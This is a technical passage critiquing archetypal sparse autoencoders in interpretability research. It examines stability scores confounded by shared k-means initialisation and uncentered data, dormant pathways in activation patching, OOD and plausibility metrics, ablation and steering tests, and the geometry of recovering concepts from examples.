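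The k-means start could reasonably be considered part of the archetypal SAE method, since it comes from the data and not from a random draw. In that case, a rerun should include k-means, with a new seed and ideally a new sample of activations. *Ablating Archetypes* did not test this. Until someone does, 0.927 shows only that archetypal runs with the same start stay close together, and the best available evidence suggests that the constraint isn't what keeps them close.

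Shared starting points have confounded other results too. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, began from the same random seed, so an earlier success in matching atoms between its layers probably depended on the shared seed. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) retrained SAEs for the vision-language model PaliGemma 2 with a new seed and data order. More than 99.5% of the 16,384 atoms in each layer had their best match at the same position in both dictionaries. The order of an SAE's atoms is arbitrary, so independent starts would produce only about one such match per layer by chance, and the runs almost certainly started from a common dictionary.

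### Why uncentered data inflate the score

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two atoms as seen from the origin. If all the data lie far to one side of the origin, the angles are small. For example, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a cosine of 0. Shifting both by 3 along the third axis gives (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3), whose cosine is 0.9, although the difference between them hasn't changed.

*Ablating Archetypes* measured this effect on k-means centroids. Before centering, the average cosine between two centroids was 0.298 for DINOv2 and 0.362 for Pythia-160m. After centering, both averages were practically zero. The effect can be even larger for atoms that are averages of several centroids, because averaging cancels some of the differences between the centroids but keeps their common offset. Fel and colleagues' paper and public code differ on centering, so it is unclear whether the offset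 affected the 0.927.

The stable rank gives some indication. It is defined as

$$\frac{\|D\|_F^2}{\|D\|_2^2},$$

which is the total squared length of the atoms divided by the part that lies along their single most common direction. A stable rank of 5.9 means that this direction accounts for 17% of the RA-SAE's total, compared with 0.7% for the TopK SAE, whose stable rank is 141.6. A common offset would have this effect. Coherence, the highest cosine between any two atoms in the same dictionary, is also higher for the RA-SAE, at 0.973 compared with 0.728. But this is weak evidence, because a single pair of near-duplicate atoms is enough to produce it.

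So both figures fit the idea that the atoms share an offset. However, the stable rank also limits how much the offset can explain. For atoms of length one, the average cosine between atoms in a dictionary can't exceed one divided by the stable rank, which is 0.17 here. Suppose every RA-SAE atom owed 17% of its squared length to a common offset. If the rest of each atom agreed between runs only as well as the TopK SAE's atoms do, the score would rise from 0.54 to

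$$0.17 + 0.83 \times 0.54 \approx 0.62.$$

For the score to reach 0.927, the rest of each atom would still have to agree at about 0.91. An offset could therefore have raised the score only slightly. Most of the gap must have another cause, and the shared start is the obvious candidate.

The low stable rank may come from something other than an offset, since atoms that are averages of data tend to line up with the directions in which the data vary most, even after centering. Fel and colleagues read a low stable rank as a sign that the dictionary is well organized. Subtracting the average atom from each dictionary and recomputing the stable rank would help distinguish these explanations.

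### Other ways to make runs agree

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) constrains the encoder and leaves the dictionary free. For each atom $d$, it requires the encoder vector $w$ that detects the atom to satisfy $w \cdot d = 1$. The motivating case is an activation that is exactly $c\,d$. The right code is then $c$, and an encoder without an offset gives $w \cdot (c\,d)$, which equals $c$ only if $w \cdot d = 1$. In ordinary SAEs, $w \cdot d$ is near 1 for many atoms but near 0 for a substantial group, and a second SAE is less likely to rediscover the atoms in that group.

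To enforce the rule, training adjusts a free vector $a$ and computes

$$w = a + \frac{1 - a \cdot d}{\|d\|^2}\, d.$$

With $d = (2, 0)$ and $a = (0.3, 1)$, the dot product $a \cdot d$ is 0.6, so the formula adds 0.1 times $d$. This gives $w = (0.5, 1)$, and $w \cdot d$ is 1.

On Gemma 2 2B, aligned TopK SAEs trained from different seeds were more similar to each other than ordinary ones were throughout training, and the gap opened early. Brzozowski and Chung attribute this to the removal of a rotational freedom between encoder and decoder. But the rule fixes just one number per atom, in a layer with 2,304 dimensions, so it can't remove much freedom. Aligned training also nearly eliminates dead atoms, which never activate, and this may also explain the gap. Dead atoms learn little from the data, so they are unlikely to match between runs, and having fewer of them would raise the score even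 if the other atoms matched no better. The method also improved reconstruction, so it has little downside, but Brzozowski and Chung tested it only on two fairly small language models.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, remove the encoder. Their method, ConSDL, solves a small optimization problem to find the best codes for each activation, and then updates the dictionary. Across two vision and two language models, including DINOv2, its dictionaries had an average stability of 0.84. That is 17.6% higher than the average of six types of SAE, but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. The six didn't include archetypal SAEs. ConSDL takes more computation to train, and they didn't test it on models with billions of parameters.

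Their results also show that duplicate atoms can inflate a stability score. One version of ConSDL for the image model CLIP scored 0.85, but 5,564 of its 12,288 atoms were duplicates. A version with a penalty on similar atoms had one duplicate and scored 0.78. If each run has several atoms for the same easy concept, they all match closely across runs, which raises the score.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* pools atoms from several runs, removes duplicates, keeps the ones that reappear most often, and briefly trains a new SAE that starts from them. The new SAE reconstructed GPT-2 activations nearly as well as an ordinary one, but this method requires training several SAEs first. Changing the sparsity rule takes less compute. In the same study, a JumpReLU SAE had 4% unstable atoms, compared with 12% for a TopK SAE with equally good reconstruction. Fel and colleagues found that the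 two types were almost equally stable on DINOv2, so changing the sparsity rule may not help with vision models.

### A test protocol

A convincing test has to show that the runs produce matching dictionaries under conditions where the dictionaries could have differed. The steps below address the problems described above.

1. **Vary everything random.** Give each run new encoder weights, a new starting dictionary and a new data order. For an archetypal SAE, also rerun k-means with a different seed, preferably on a different sample of activations. Use at least three runs, since a single pair gives no idea of the spread.
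2. **Separate the constraint from the start.** Train archetypal and ordinary SAEs, each with a shared k-means start and with independent starts. If the archetypal SAE wins only when the start is shared, the constraint isn't what makes it stable.
3. **Keep the rest equal.** Use the same number of atoms, sparsity and amount of data for every method, because all three affect the overlap.
4. **Center the activations.** Subtract the mean before running k-means and before training. Then check the average cosine between different atoms in the same dictionary. If it is well above zero, the atoms share an offset that inflates the score.
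5. **Plot the distance from step zero.** With independent starts, the curve should begin near the level for random directions, which is a distance of about 0.87 for 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, and then fall. A curve that begins at zero shows that the runs started from the same dictionary. Another warning sign is that most atoms match at the same position in the list. Plot the reconstruction error alongside, and keep training if it has levelled off while the distance is still falling.
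6. **Count dead and duplicate atoms.** *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends reporting both along with stability and reconstruction error. Compute the score again without them.
7. **Show the distribution.** Report the share of atoms with a cosine above 0.7 as well as the mean, and break the results down by how often the atoms are active. A high average can hide rare concepts that change with every run.
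8. **Repeat the test on a network with random weights.** If its dictionaries agree just as well, the agreement comes from the method or the input data and not from anything the network has learned.

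## Testing whether grounded concepts are ones the model uses

A concept direction can resemble real activations and reappear in every training run without affecting what the network does. Suppose an image model's activations record the brand of camera that took each picture, but no later layer uses this information. An atom for camera brand could be a weighted average of thousands of real activations, yet removing it wouldn't change the output. To find out whether the model uses a concept, researchers have to change it inside the model and watch the output, or at least check which later weights respond to it. Besides stability, Fel and colleagues tested archetypal SAEs for closeness to real data, alignment with a classifier's weights and the ability to detect known objects. Of these tests, only alignment concerns what the model could do with an atom.

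### Dormant pathways

Measuring an intervention's effect on the output can also mislead, because the intervention may change the output through a route the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed this for activation patching, which copies part of an activation from one input's run into another's. Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units. An input $x$ produces the activation $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network returns $x$. The first unit is disconnected, meaning it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is zero for every input.

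Suppose the run on input 1 has the activation (1, 0, 1), and we patch in the run on input 3 along the direction (1, 1, 0). The runs differ by 2 in the first unit and by 0 in the second. Patching along this direction splits the difference equally between the two units, which gives (2, 1, 1). The patch has activated the second unit, which no real input activates, yet the output is now 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as if we had patched the place where the network stores its input.

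Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, using sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John then gives something to someone. The model should complete each sentence with "Mary". They looked for a direction in one feed-forward layer with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output in the intended way. Patching the direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, while patching the whole layer strengthened that preference by 8%. To check for a dormant pathway, they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore. Patching along the remainder should work about as well if the direction is genuine, but the effect fell to 13.5%.

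Researchers disagree about whether such cases should be called illusions. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this definition would also count some intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating the three hidden units in the small example can turn the "illusory" direction into the faithful one.

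The training objective seems to matter a great deal. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared learned directions with whole-state patching, which copies the entire activation without learning anything. On a movie-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a DAS direction at the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as whole-state patching did. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect of the whole state instead of rewarding larger effects.

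SAEs, archetypal or not, are trained to reconstruct activations, not to change the output, so they should be less likely than DAS to find dormant pathways. Fel and colleagues cite the work of Makelov and colleagues as a reason to keep SAE atoms close to the data, but the evidence in that work comes from directions trained for their effect on the output.

### What the hull rules out

Grounding solves the three-unit example. Every real activation there is a multiple of (1, 0, 1), so every weighted average is too, and no atom in the hull can point along (1, 1, 0). In general, if centered activations never vary along a direction, no atom in their hull has any component along it. If they vary slightly along a direction, an atom can still point along it, but only if the atom is short. Grounding therefore doesn't resolve the more realistic case, in which a pathway is nearly dormant.

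An ordinary SAE gets much of the same protection without the constraint. Its best atoms for given codes are also weighted sums of activations, so they have no component along directions in which the centered data never vary. Fel and colleagues argue that gradient descent can make unconstrained atoms drift away from the data, because one term of the update depends on the current atoms. That term can move an atom out of the hull, but for small steps it shrinks any component along a direction in which the data never vary. An atom that never activates is an exception, because training leaves it where it started.

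Intervening with a grounded atom can also produce an activation unlike those the model normally has. In the earlier five-point example, (4, 0) and (0, 4) are both data points, but their sum, (4, 4), is far outside the data's hull. The constraint applies to the atom, not to the activation that results from adding it.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, suggest projecting the changed activation back onto the hull of the class it should now belong to. In their example, a small circuit assigns an activation to class A if its score is positive. Two real class-A activations score 0.25 and 0.5, and two real class-B activations score 0. Adding the difference between the class averages to the class-B activations gives both a positive score, but one of these scores comes entirely from a unit that is inactive for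 all four real activations. Projecting onto the class-A hull turns that unit off and returns the score to 0, which Grant and colleagues take as confirmation that the effect came from moving the activation away from the real data.

This remedy can fail because the network may not respond to a point in the hull as it does to the real examples around it. With the same numbers, both changed activations project onto the midpoint between the two real class-A activations. That midpoint also scores 0, so the circuit doesn't classify the average of two real class-A examples as class A. The projection also reduces the second changed activation's score to 0, although that score came from a unit that one of the real class-A activations uses.

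### Distance from real activations

Fel and colleagues measure closeness to data with an out-of-distribution (OOD) score. For a dictionary of $m$ atoms $D_i$ and activations $A_j$, it is

$$\mathrm{OOD}(D) = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j}\,\cos(D_i, A_j),$$

which is one minus the average cosine similarity between an atom and the real activation closest to it in direction. A dictionary of exemplars scores 0 by construction. On DINOv2, the RA-SAE scored 0.060, compared with 0.087 for convex NMF, 0.430 for semi-NMF, 0.451 for the original type of SAE and 0.551 for both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

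They also prove a bound for atoms in the hull. Suppose that every activation has length one, and that all the activations an atom averages are at right angles to one another. If $W_{ij}$ is the weight of activation $j$ in atom $i$, the dot product of the two is exactly $W_{ij}$. The atom's length is at most one, so dividing by it can't make the cosine smaller than $W_{ij}$. Atom $i$'s score is therefore at most

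$$1 - \max_j W_{ij}.$$

Assuming right angles is strange, because the usual reason to average activations is that they are similar. The proof still works for similar activations, since positive cosines between them bring the atom closer to each one. The proof fails when some of the cosines are negative, as is common in centered data. For example, the midpoint of (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6) is (0.1, 0.3), whose cosine with each is 0.32. If these are the only two activations, the score is 0.68, above the proof's bound of 0.5.

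Even where the assumption holds, the bound is weak. An equal average of ten perpendicular activations has a bound of 0.9 and an actual score of 0.68. The bound guarantees a score of at most 0.06 only if an atom has a weight of at least 0.94 on one activation. In practice, an atom may equal a k-means centroid of thousands of patches. A typical patch then has a weight of about 0.0001, so the bound allows almost any score. The theorem therefore does not explain the 0.060 found in experiments.

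The likely explanation is that RA-SAE atoms start at centroids, in the middle of clusters of real activations, and don't move far. Training a TopK SAE from the same start would show how much the constraint adds, but Fel and colleagues didn't report one. A common offset could also lower the score, just as it raised the cosines between centroids in *Ablating Archetypes*. The average of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) scores 0.29 against those two points, but only 0.03 if all three are shifted by 3 along the third axis. The RA-SAE's stable rank limits the offset, so it probably explains only a small part of the 0.060.

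More fundamentally, computing the score doesn't involve running the model. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, provide some evidence on whether closeness to data can replace a causal test. They planted hidden pathways, inactive on all their test prompts, in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They then patched activations and recorded which patches produced the intended answer only because of a planted pathway. On a pronoun task, these patched activations tended to be closer to real activations than the genuine successes were, the opposite of what we would expect if closeness were a good sign of the right mechanism. A wrong-mechanism success was farther from its nearest real activations than a genuine one only 21% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This figure never exceeded 62% on any task. Liu and Chen measured patched activations rather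 than atoms, but their results give little reason to treat a low OOD score as a sign that the model uses a concept.

### Alignment with classifier weights

The plausibility benchmark compares atoms with the last layer of an image classifier, which has one weight vector $v_i$ for each of $c$ classes. With all vectors scaled to length one, the score is

$$\mathrm{Plausibility} = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\max_j\,(v_i \cdot D_j),$$

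the average cosine between a class's weights and the best-matching atom. These are the results for dictionaries of 32,000 atoms:

| Model | TopK SAE | A-SAE | RA-SAE, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Vision transformer | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

For comparison, 32,000 random directions in ResNet50's 2,048 dimensions would score about 0.09.

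This test comes closest to measuring use. In ResNet50, the classifier averages the patches of the last layer and multiplies the result by the class weights $v_i$. Adding atom $D_j$ to every patch therefore changes the score of class $i$ by exactly $v_i \cdot D_j$ times the amount added. But this product measures only the effect of adding the atom, not how often the atom is active on real images. The test also favors atoms that stand for a whole class. An atom for "ears" could help identify hundreds of animals without closely matching any of their weight vectors.

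Averages of examples also have a head start, because of how classifiers learn. If training minimizes the usual cross-entropy loss plus a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|v_i\|^2$ on the weights, then at a minimum

$$\lambda v_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(y_{ni} - p_{ni})\,a_n.$$

Here $a_n$ is the averaged activation for image $n$, $y_{ni}$ is 1 if the image belongs to class $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_{ni}$ is the probability the classifier gives that class. The weights for "rabbit" are a weighted sum of rabbit activations minus a weighted sum of the others. The centroid of a k-means cluster made up mostly of rabbit patches would tend to point the same way, before any SAE training. K-means doesn't use the labels, so its clusters may mix classes, but alignment is likely enough to make a dictionary of plain centroids the obvious baseline.

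The only baseline in Fel and colleagues' plausibility results is a TopK SAE. An A-SAE starts training as a dictionary of k-means centroids, so scoring it before and after training would show how much of its 0.61 plausibility score comes from k-means.

Two patterns in the results also make it doubtful that the hull constraint is responsible. With 32,000 atoms, the best score for each of the three models came from $\delta = 1$, the loosest bound tested. On ResNet50, an A-SAE with only 512 atoms scored 0.59. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so hundreds of them had to share their best atom with another class, yet using over 60 times as many atoms raised the score by only 0.02. This could happen if most of the atoms and class weights share a component. Such a component in the class weights would not affect the classifier's predictions, because adding the same vector to every $v_i$ shifts all class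 scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Subtracting the average class weight before computing the score would remove it.

### Finding objects in collages

The soft identifiability benchmark asks whether a dictionary can pick out concepts that the researchers put into the data themselves. Fel and colleagues generated pictures of objects such as gems, flowers and playing cards, and made twelve datasets from them. Each image is a collage of four objects from a set of 9 to 20. An image model turns every collage into a single averaged activation, and each method then learns a dictionary with as many atoms as there are objects. For object $j$, the score is the accuracy of the best single-code detector,

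$$\mathrm{Accuracy}_j = \max_{\lambda,\,i}\,P\big((z_i > \lambda) = y_j\big),$$

where $z_i$ is the code of atom $i$, $\lambda$ is a threshold, and $y_j$ records whether the object is in the image.

On DINOv2, the A-SAE scored 0.95 and the TopK SAE 0.81. That looks like a contest between two good methods, but most objects are missing from most images, so a detector can be right most of the time without detecting anything. If the four objects are always different, each of $c$ objects appears in an average of $4/c$ of the images. A detector that never fires is then right with probability

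$$1 - \frac{4}{c},$$

which is 0.56 for 9 objects and 0.80 for 20.

The published scores give a good idea of how a detector that never fires would score on average across the twelve datasets. Every method can do at least as well as this silent detector by setting its threshold to the largest code, so the lowest score any method achieved on a dataset is an upper limit on the silent detector's score there. These limits average 0.76. The last column below shows the share of the silent detector's errors that each method avoids, calculated from this average.

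| Method | Accuracy on DINOv2 | Errors avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Convex NMF | 0.76 | 3% |
| k-means | 0.77 | 4% |
| TopK SAE | 0.81 | 23% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.83 | 30% |
| RA-SAE | 0.94 | 77% |
| A-SAE | 0.95 | 79% |

K-means barely beats a detector that never fires. It couldn't have done very well, because it assigns each collage to only one cluster, and each collage contains four objects. If the $c$ clusters are equally large, each fires on $1/c$ of the images and misses at least three quarters of its object's appearances, so its accuracy is at most $1 - 3/c$, or 0.85 for 20 objects.

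Correcting for the silent detector makes the archetypal SAE's lead look larger, and the lead is similar on the other three image models tested. This is the strongest of the three results. But the hull constraint alone can't explain it, since convex NMF also confines its atoms to the data's hull and does no better than k-means. The score doesn't depend directly on where the atoms are, because it uses only the codes. Those come from the encoder, which is unconstrained in the archetypal SAE. This test also lacks the most informative comparison, an ordinary SAE that starts from the same centroids.

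The dictionaries in this test also have at most 20 atoms, so the result may not carry over to dictionaries of normal size. A code that reliably indicates a ruby shows that the activation contains information about rubies, but it isn't evidence that the model uses that information.

### Ablating and steering atoms

Ablation switches a concept off and steering turns it up. Both can use the same formula, which *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) applies to models that control robots. If $h$ is an activation, $z$ its codes and $z'$ the codes after multiplying the chosen one by $\alpha$, the new activation is

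$$h' = h + (z' - z)D.$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ ablates the concept, and $\alpha > 1$ amplifies it. If a patch has a code of 0.8 for fur, ablation subtracts 0.8 times the fur atom and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part the SAE failed to reconstruct. Replacing the whole activation with an edited reconstruction would mix the concept's effect with the effect of the SAE's reconstruction errors.

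A change in the output after an intervention is weak evidence that the model uses a concept unless it is compared with a control. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) ablates matched random atoms as a control. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppresses an atom's code. In a separate test, it blurs the part of the image where the atom is most active and, as a control, a random part of the same image. The result also depends on where the effect is measured. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) shows that a probe misses the effect of an ablation entirely if the ablation changes only positions the probe doesn't read.

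Ablating and steering the same atom can give different results. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy network with 22 known features and matched atoms to features by an absolute cosine of at least 0.90. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matched atoms never activated when their feature was present, so ablating them did nothing. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 never did. Some of these inactive atoms had a cosine of almost exactly 1. One cause is that the network stores some pairs of features as opposite directions. An atom for one feature then matches the other almost perfectly when signs are ignored, but SAE codes can't be negative, so the atom stays inactive when the other feature is present. It can still steer the feature it fails to detect. In GPT-2 small, 1 of 7 matched atoms was inactive in this way. Like cosine, the OOD and plausibility scores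 depend only on the dictionary, so they would miss this problem.

The evidence is more convincing when detection and steering agree. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) edits camera images, for instance by turning a green light red or adding a pedestrian, and records how much each atom's code changes. It then amplifies the same atoms on their own and measures the effect on braking. Atoms that responded more to the edits also tended to cause more of the expected braking.

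No published study appears to have ablated or steered the atoms of an archetypal SAE. Fel and colleagues didn't do so in their original work, and the later study of 32,000 DINOv2 concepts instead ranked atoms by their codes and their alignment with probes.

There is more evidence for directions that come from examples in a looser sense, such as the average activation for one class minus the average for another. Because of the subtraction, such a direction need not lie in the hull. In models without planted pathways, Liu and Chen tested whether successful patches relied on unusual activity in later layers. They forced each later neuron to stay within the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. At most 0.2% of the successful mean-difference patches depended heavily on out-of-range activity, as did at most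 0.8% of the successful DAS patches. This is reassuring about one kind of dormant pathway, but the same check caught at most 2.6% of the wrong-mechanism successes on planted pathways that kept every neuron within its normal range.

Results on steering strength are mixed. In the language-model tests by Shafran and colleagues, mean differences generally did better than SAE atoms. However, *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which SAE directions were better at inserting and removing concepts. Neither comparison isolates the effect of tying a direction to data, because the methods differ in many other ways.

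To test directly whether the model uses grounded concepts, one could ablate and steer atoms from an archetypal SAE, an ordinary SAE with the same k-means start, and the untrained centroids, all at the same sparsity. Each code would stay within the range it reaches on real inputs, so that steering doesn't push the activation far from the data. Patching the whole state would show how large an effect to expect, and any atom with a larger effect would need a closer look.

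## Finding concepts that never occur alone in the data

Ablation and steering can only test concepts that are in the dictionary. A dictionary built from real examples may lack a concept that never occurs alone, because every example of it also contains something else. Averaging many examples can dilute this extra content, and subtracting other examples can cancel it. How well either method works depends on what else appears with the concept.

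### Ten concepts at a time

Suppose a layer represents $m$ concepts as orthogonal unit vectors. Every activation is the unweighted sum of exactly $k$ of them, and all combinations of $k$ concepts are equally common. The collages that Fel and colleagues used, which include no single-object images, resemble this with $k = 4$. An activation then has length $\sqrt{k}$, and its cosine similarity with each concept it contains is $1/\sqrt{k}$. For $k = 10$, that is 0.32, or an angle of 72°, and no exemplar can be closer to a concept's direction.

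Averaging examples that share a concept keeps that concept at full strength while the others thin out. The purest point in the hull is the equal average of all the examples that contain the concept. It has a 1 in the concept's own coordinate and $(k-1)/(m-1)$ in each of the others, so its cosine with the concept is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{(k-1)^2}{m-1}}}.$$

When 10 out of 1,000 concepts occur at a time, this value is 0.96. The table shows how a typical average approaches this value as it includes more randomly chosen examples of the concept.

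| Examples averaged | Cosine with the concept | Typical cosine with the averaged examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| all | 0.96 | 0.33 |

As the atom becomes purer, it moves away from the data, because the two cosines in each row always multiply to $1/\sqrt{k}$. An average of length $L$ has cosine $1/L$ with the concept, because its coordinate for that concept is 1. Its dot products with its own examples average $L^2$, so its cosines with them average $L/\sqrt{k}$.

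Choosing better examples can't remove the conflict, because every example is at least 72° from every concept. An atom within 16° of a concept is therefore at least 56° from every example. A low out-of-distribution score would then be a bad sign, since atoms close to the examples are far from the concepts. The RA-SAE's atoms on DINOv2 had an average cosine of 0.94 with the nearest activation, which is about 20°. In the 10-at-a-time data, an atom that close to an example would be at least 52° from every concept. Real activations may be closer to the concepts, because concepts vary in strength. If one concept is three times as strong as each of nine others, the example's cosine with it is 0.71, or about 45°.

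Averaging works well only if $(k-1)^2$ is much smaller than $m-1$. When 100 of 1,000 concepts occur at a time, the best average reaches only 0.30. If each active code in the DINOv2 dictionaries were a separate concept, averages could reach only 0.22 with about 200 of 2,000 codes active, but more than 0.999 with 8 of 32,000 active.

### Subtracting examples

If three concepts occur only in pairs, the examples are (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The weighted average closest in direction to the first concept is (1, 0.5, 0.5), with a cosine of 0.82. But adding the first two examples and subtracting the third gives (2, 0, 0), which points exactly in the concept's direction. The weights 1, 1 and −1 sum to one, but the negative weight puts the result outside the convex hull of the examples.

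The most common way to subtract examples is a difference of means, the average with the concept minus the average without it. The weights on the examples sum to zero, so any constant offset in the activations cancels. When concepts occur $k$ at a time, the "with" average has $(k-1)/(m-1)$ of every other concept and the "without" average has $k/(m-1)$. The difference has a 1 for the concept and $-1/(m-1)$ for each of the others, and its cosine with the concept is

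$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{m}}.$$

For 1,000 concepts this is 0.9995, whether they occur 10 or 100 at a time. The small error arises because every example has the same number of concepts, so an example with the concept has one fewer of the others. Subtracting only $(k-1)/k$ of the "without" average would give the concept exactly, but a constant offset would no longer cancel.

A difference of means requires someone to label which examples contain the concept, but a dictionary is supposed to find concepts that nobody has labelled. The difference of means also includes other concepts that tend to accompany the target, each in proportion to how much more often it occurs with the target than without it. If water appears in 90% of pictures with boats and 10% of pictures without them, the estimated boat direction includes 0.8 of the water direction, and its cosine with the true boat direction falls to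 0.78. Comparing pictures of boats on water with pictures of water without boats removes this error.

### Concepts that are tied together

Some concepts occur only alongside another particular concept. Every labrador is a dog, so every example with the labrador concept also has the dog concept. If both have equal strength, any average of examples contains at least as much dog as labrador, so its cosine with the labrador concept can't exceed 0.71. Averaging examples of other dogs can isolate the dog concept, because they lack the labrador concept. Subtracting the average of other dogs from the average of labradors can isolate the labrador concept. Subtracting the average of everything else instead would leave most of the dog concept in.

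Two concepts may also occur only together, and always at the same strength. Any weighted sum of such examples, even with negative weights, then contains equal amounts of both, so no linear method can exceed a cosine of 0.71 with either. Non-linear methods can't separate them either, because a single concept pointing halfway between the two would produce exactly the same activations. Separating them requires new inputs that contain only one of them. If their strengths vary separately, the existing data may be enough. For example, subtracting an example with strengths (1, 1) from one with strengths (2, 1) leaves (1, 0), which contains only the first concept.

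### What centering changes

The limits on averages apply to data that have not been centered. In centered data, as with convex NMF and the A-SAE, the hull limits an atom's length but not its direction. To see why, start at the data's mean $\mu$, where each of the $n$ data points has weight $1/n$, and take a small step directly away from data point $x_i$:

$$\mu - t(x_i - \mu) = (1+t)\mu - t x_i.$$

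This gives every other point a weight of $(1+t)/n$ and $x_i$ a weight of $(1+t)/n - t$. The weights still sum to one, and none is negative as long as $t$ is at most $1/(n-1)$. So a small enough step from the mean, towards or away from any data point, stays in the hull. Combining these steps gives a short step in any direction in which the data vary. Centering makes the mean the origin, so each of these short steps is a possible atom.

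How short the atom has to be depends on the concept. When 10 out of 1,000 concepts occur at a time, the centered average of examples with a concept has a length of 0.99 and a cosine of 0.9995 with the concept. An atom in the opposite direction, which represents the concept's absence, can only be 0.01 long. Suppose dogs appear in 10% of the data and labradors in 1%, independently of everything else. An average in which all the dogs are labradors, but dogs are no more common than usual, differs from the mean by only 0.09 times the labrador concept. An atom of that length needs codes 11 times as large as an atom of length one, and training may never find it.

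Centering does not remove the conflict between purity and closeness. In the 10-at-a-time data, the almost pure atom still has a cosine of only 0.31 with the nearest centered example. Centering also cannot separate concepts that always occur together, because the data never vary in a way that distinguishes them. *Ablating Archetypes* reports that the released code for archetypal SAEs skips centering. If so, the stricter limits for uncentered data apply to each atom unless the relaxation bound $\delta$ lets it turn far enough to escape them.

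### Placing atoms outside the data

Some factorization methods look beyond the data points for pure concepts, without using labels. If the codes of each data point are non-negative and sum to one, the point lies in a simplex whose corners are the pure concepts. Successive projection works only if there is a data point at every corner, a condition called separability or the pure-pixel assumption. *Non-negative Matrix Factorization via Archetypal Analysis* illustrates the problem with 500 points in a plane that include no pure examples. Successive projection estimated the three corners badly because it could only choose data points, while a method that allowed estimates outside the convex hull of the data came closer.

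Alcacer and colleagues describe archetypal analysis as enclosing the data from the inside and minimum-volume methods as enclosing them from the outside. A minimum-volume method looks for the smallest simplex that contains all the data and uses its corners as atoms. The data must include points on the sides of the true simplex, where one concept is completely absent, but they don't have to reach its corners.

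The "sufficiently scattered" condition makes this precise by requiring the hull of the codes to contain the largest ball that fits inside the simplex. A further technical rule excludes borderline cases. For three concepts, the ball is the circle that touches the middle of each side of the triangle. In *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition*, Barbarino, Gillis and Saha (2025) note that each of the $r$ concepts must be absent from at least $r-1$ data points. If the condition holds, there is no noise, and the number of concepts equals the rank of the data, the smallest simplex is the true one.

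In *Identifiability of the Simplex Volume Minimization Criterion for Blind Hyperspectral Unmixing*, Lin, Ma and colleagues (2014) worked out how pure the examples must be when each contains only two concepts. They assume that every pair of concepts has one example where the first dominates and one where the second does. If there are three concepts in the dataset, the dominant one must make up more than two thirds of each of these examples, so 70/30 mixtures are pure enough. If there are four or more, more than half is enough. If there are only two, both must have pure examples.

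They left mixtures of three or more concepts open, but their theorem also covers data in which each example contains $k$ concepts. Dividing each activation by $k$ gives each concept present a code of $1/k$, and the hull of these codes contains every valid set of codes with no entry above $1/k$. With $m$ concepts, the largest entry in the inscribed ball is $2/m$, so the ball fits strictly inside the hull if $k < m/2$. A minimum-volume method would therefore recover all 1,000 concepts exactly from examples that each contain 10. It would fail for three concepts that occur two at a time. Those examples form a triangle whose corners are the three pairs, so the method would return the pairs instead of the concepts.

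The method also fails for labradors. The true simplex has one corner for "dog" and another for "labrador". Moving the labrador corner halfway towards the dog corner halves the volume, and the smaller simplex still contains all the data because no example has more labrador than dog. So the method would return one atom for "dog" and another that mixes the two equally.

The table compares the highest cosine with a concept that each method reaches on noiseless, uncentered data.

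| How the concept occurs | Average of examples | Difference of means | Minimum volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 at a time out of 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.9995 | 1 |
| 100 at a time out of 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.9995 | 1 |
| 2 at a time out of 3 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Only with one other concept | 0.71 | 1, if every example compared has the other concept | 0.71 |
| Always with the same concept, at equal strength | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

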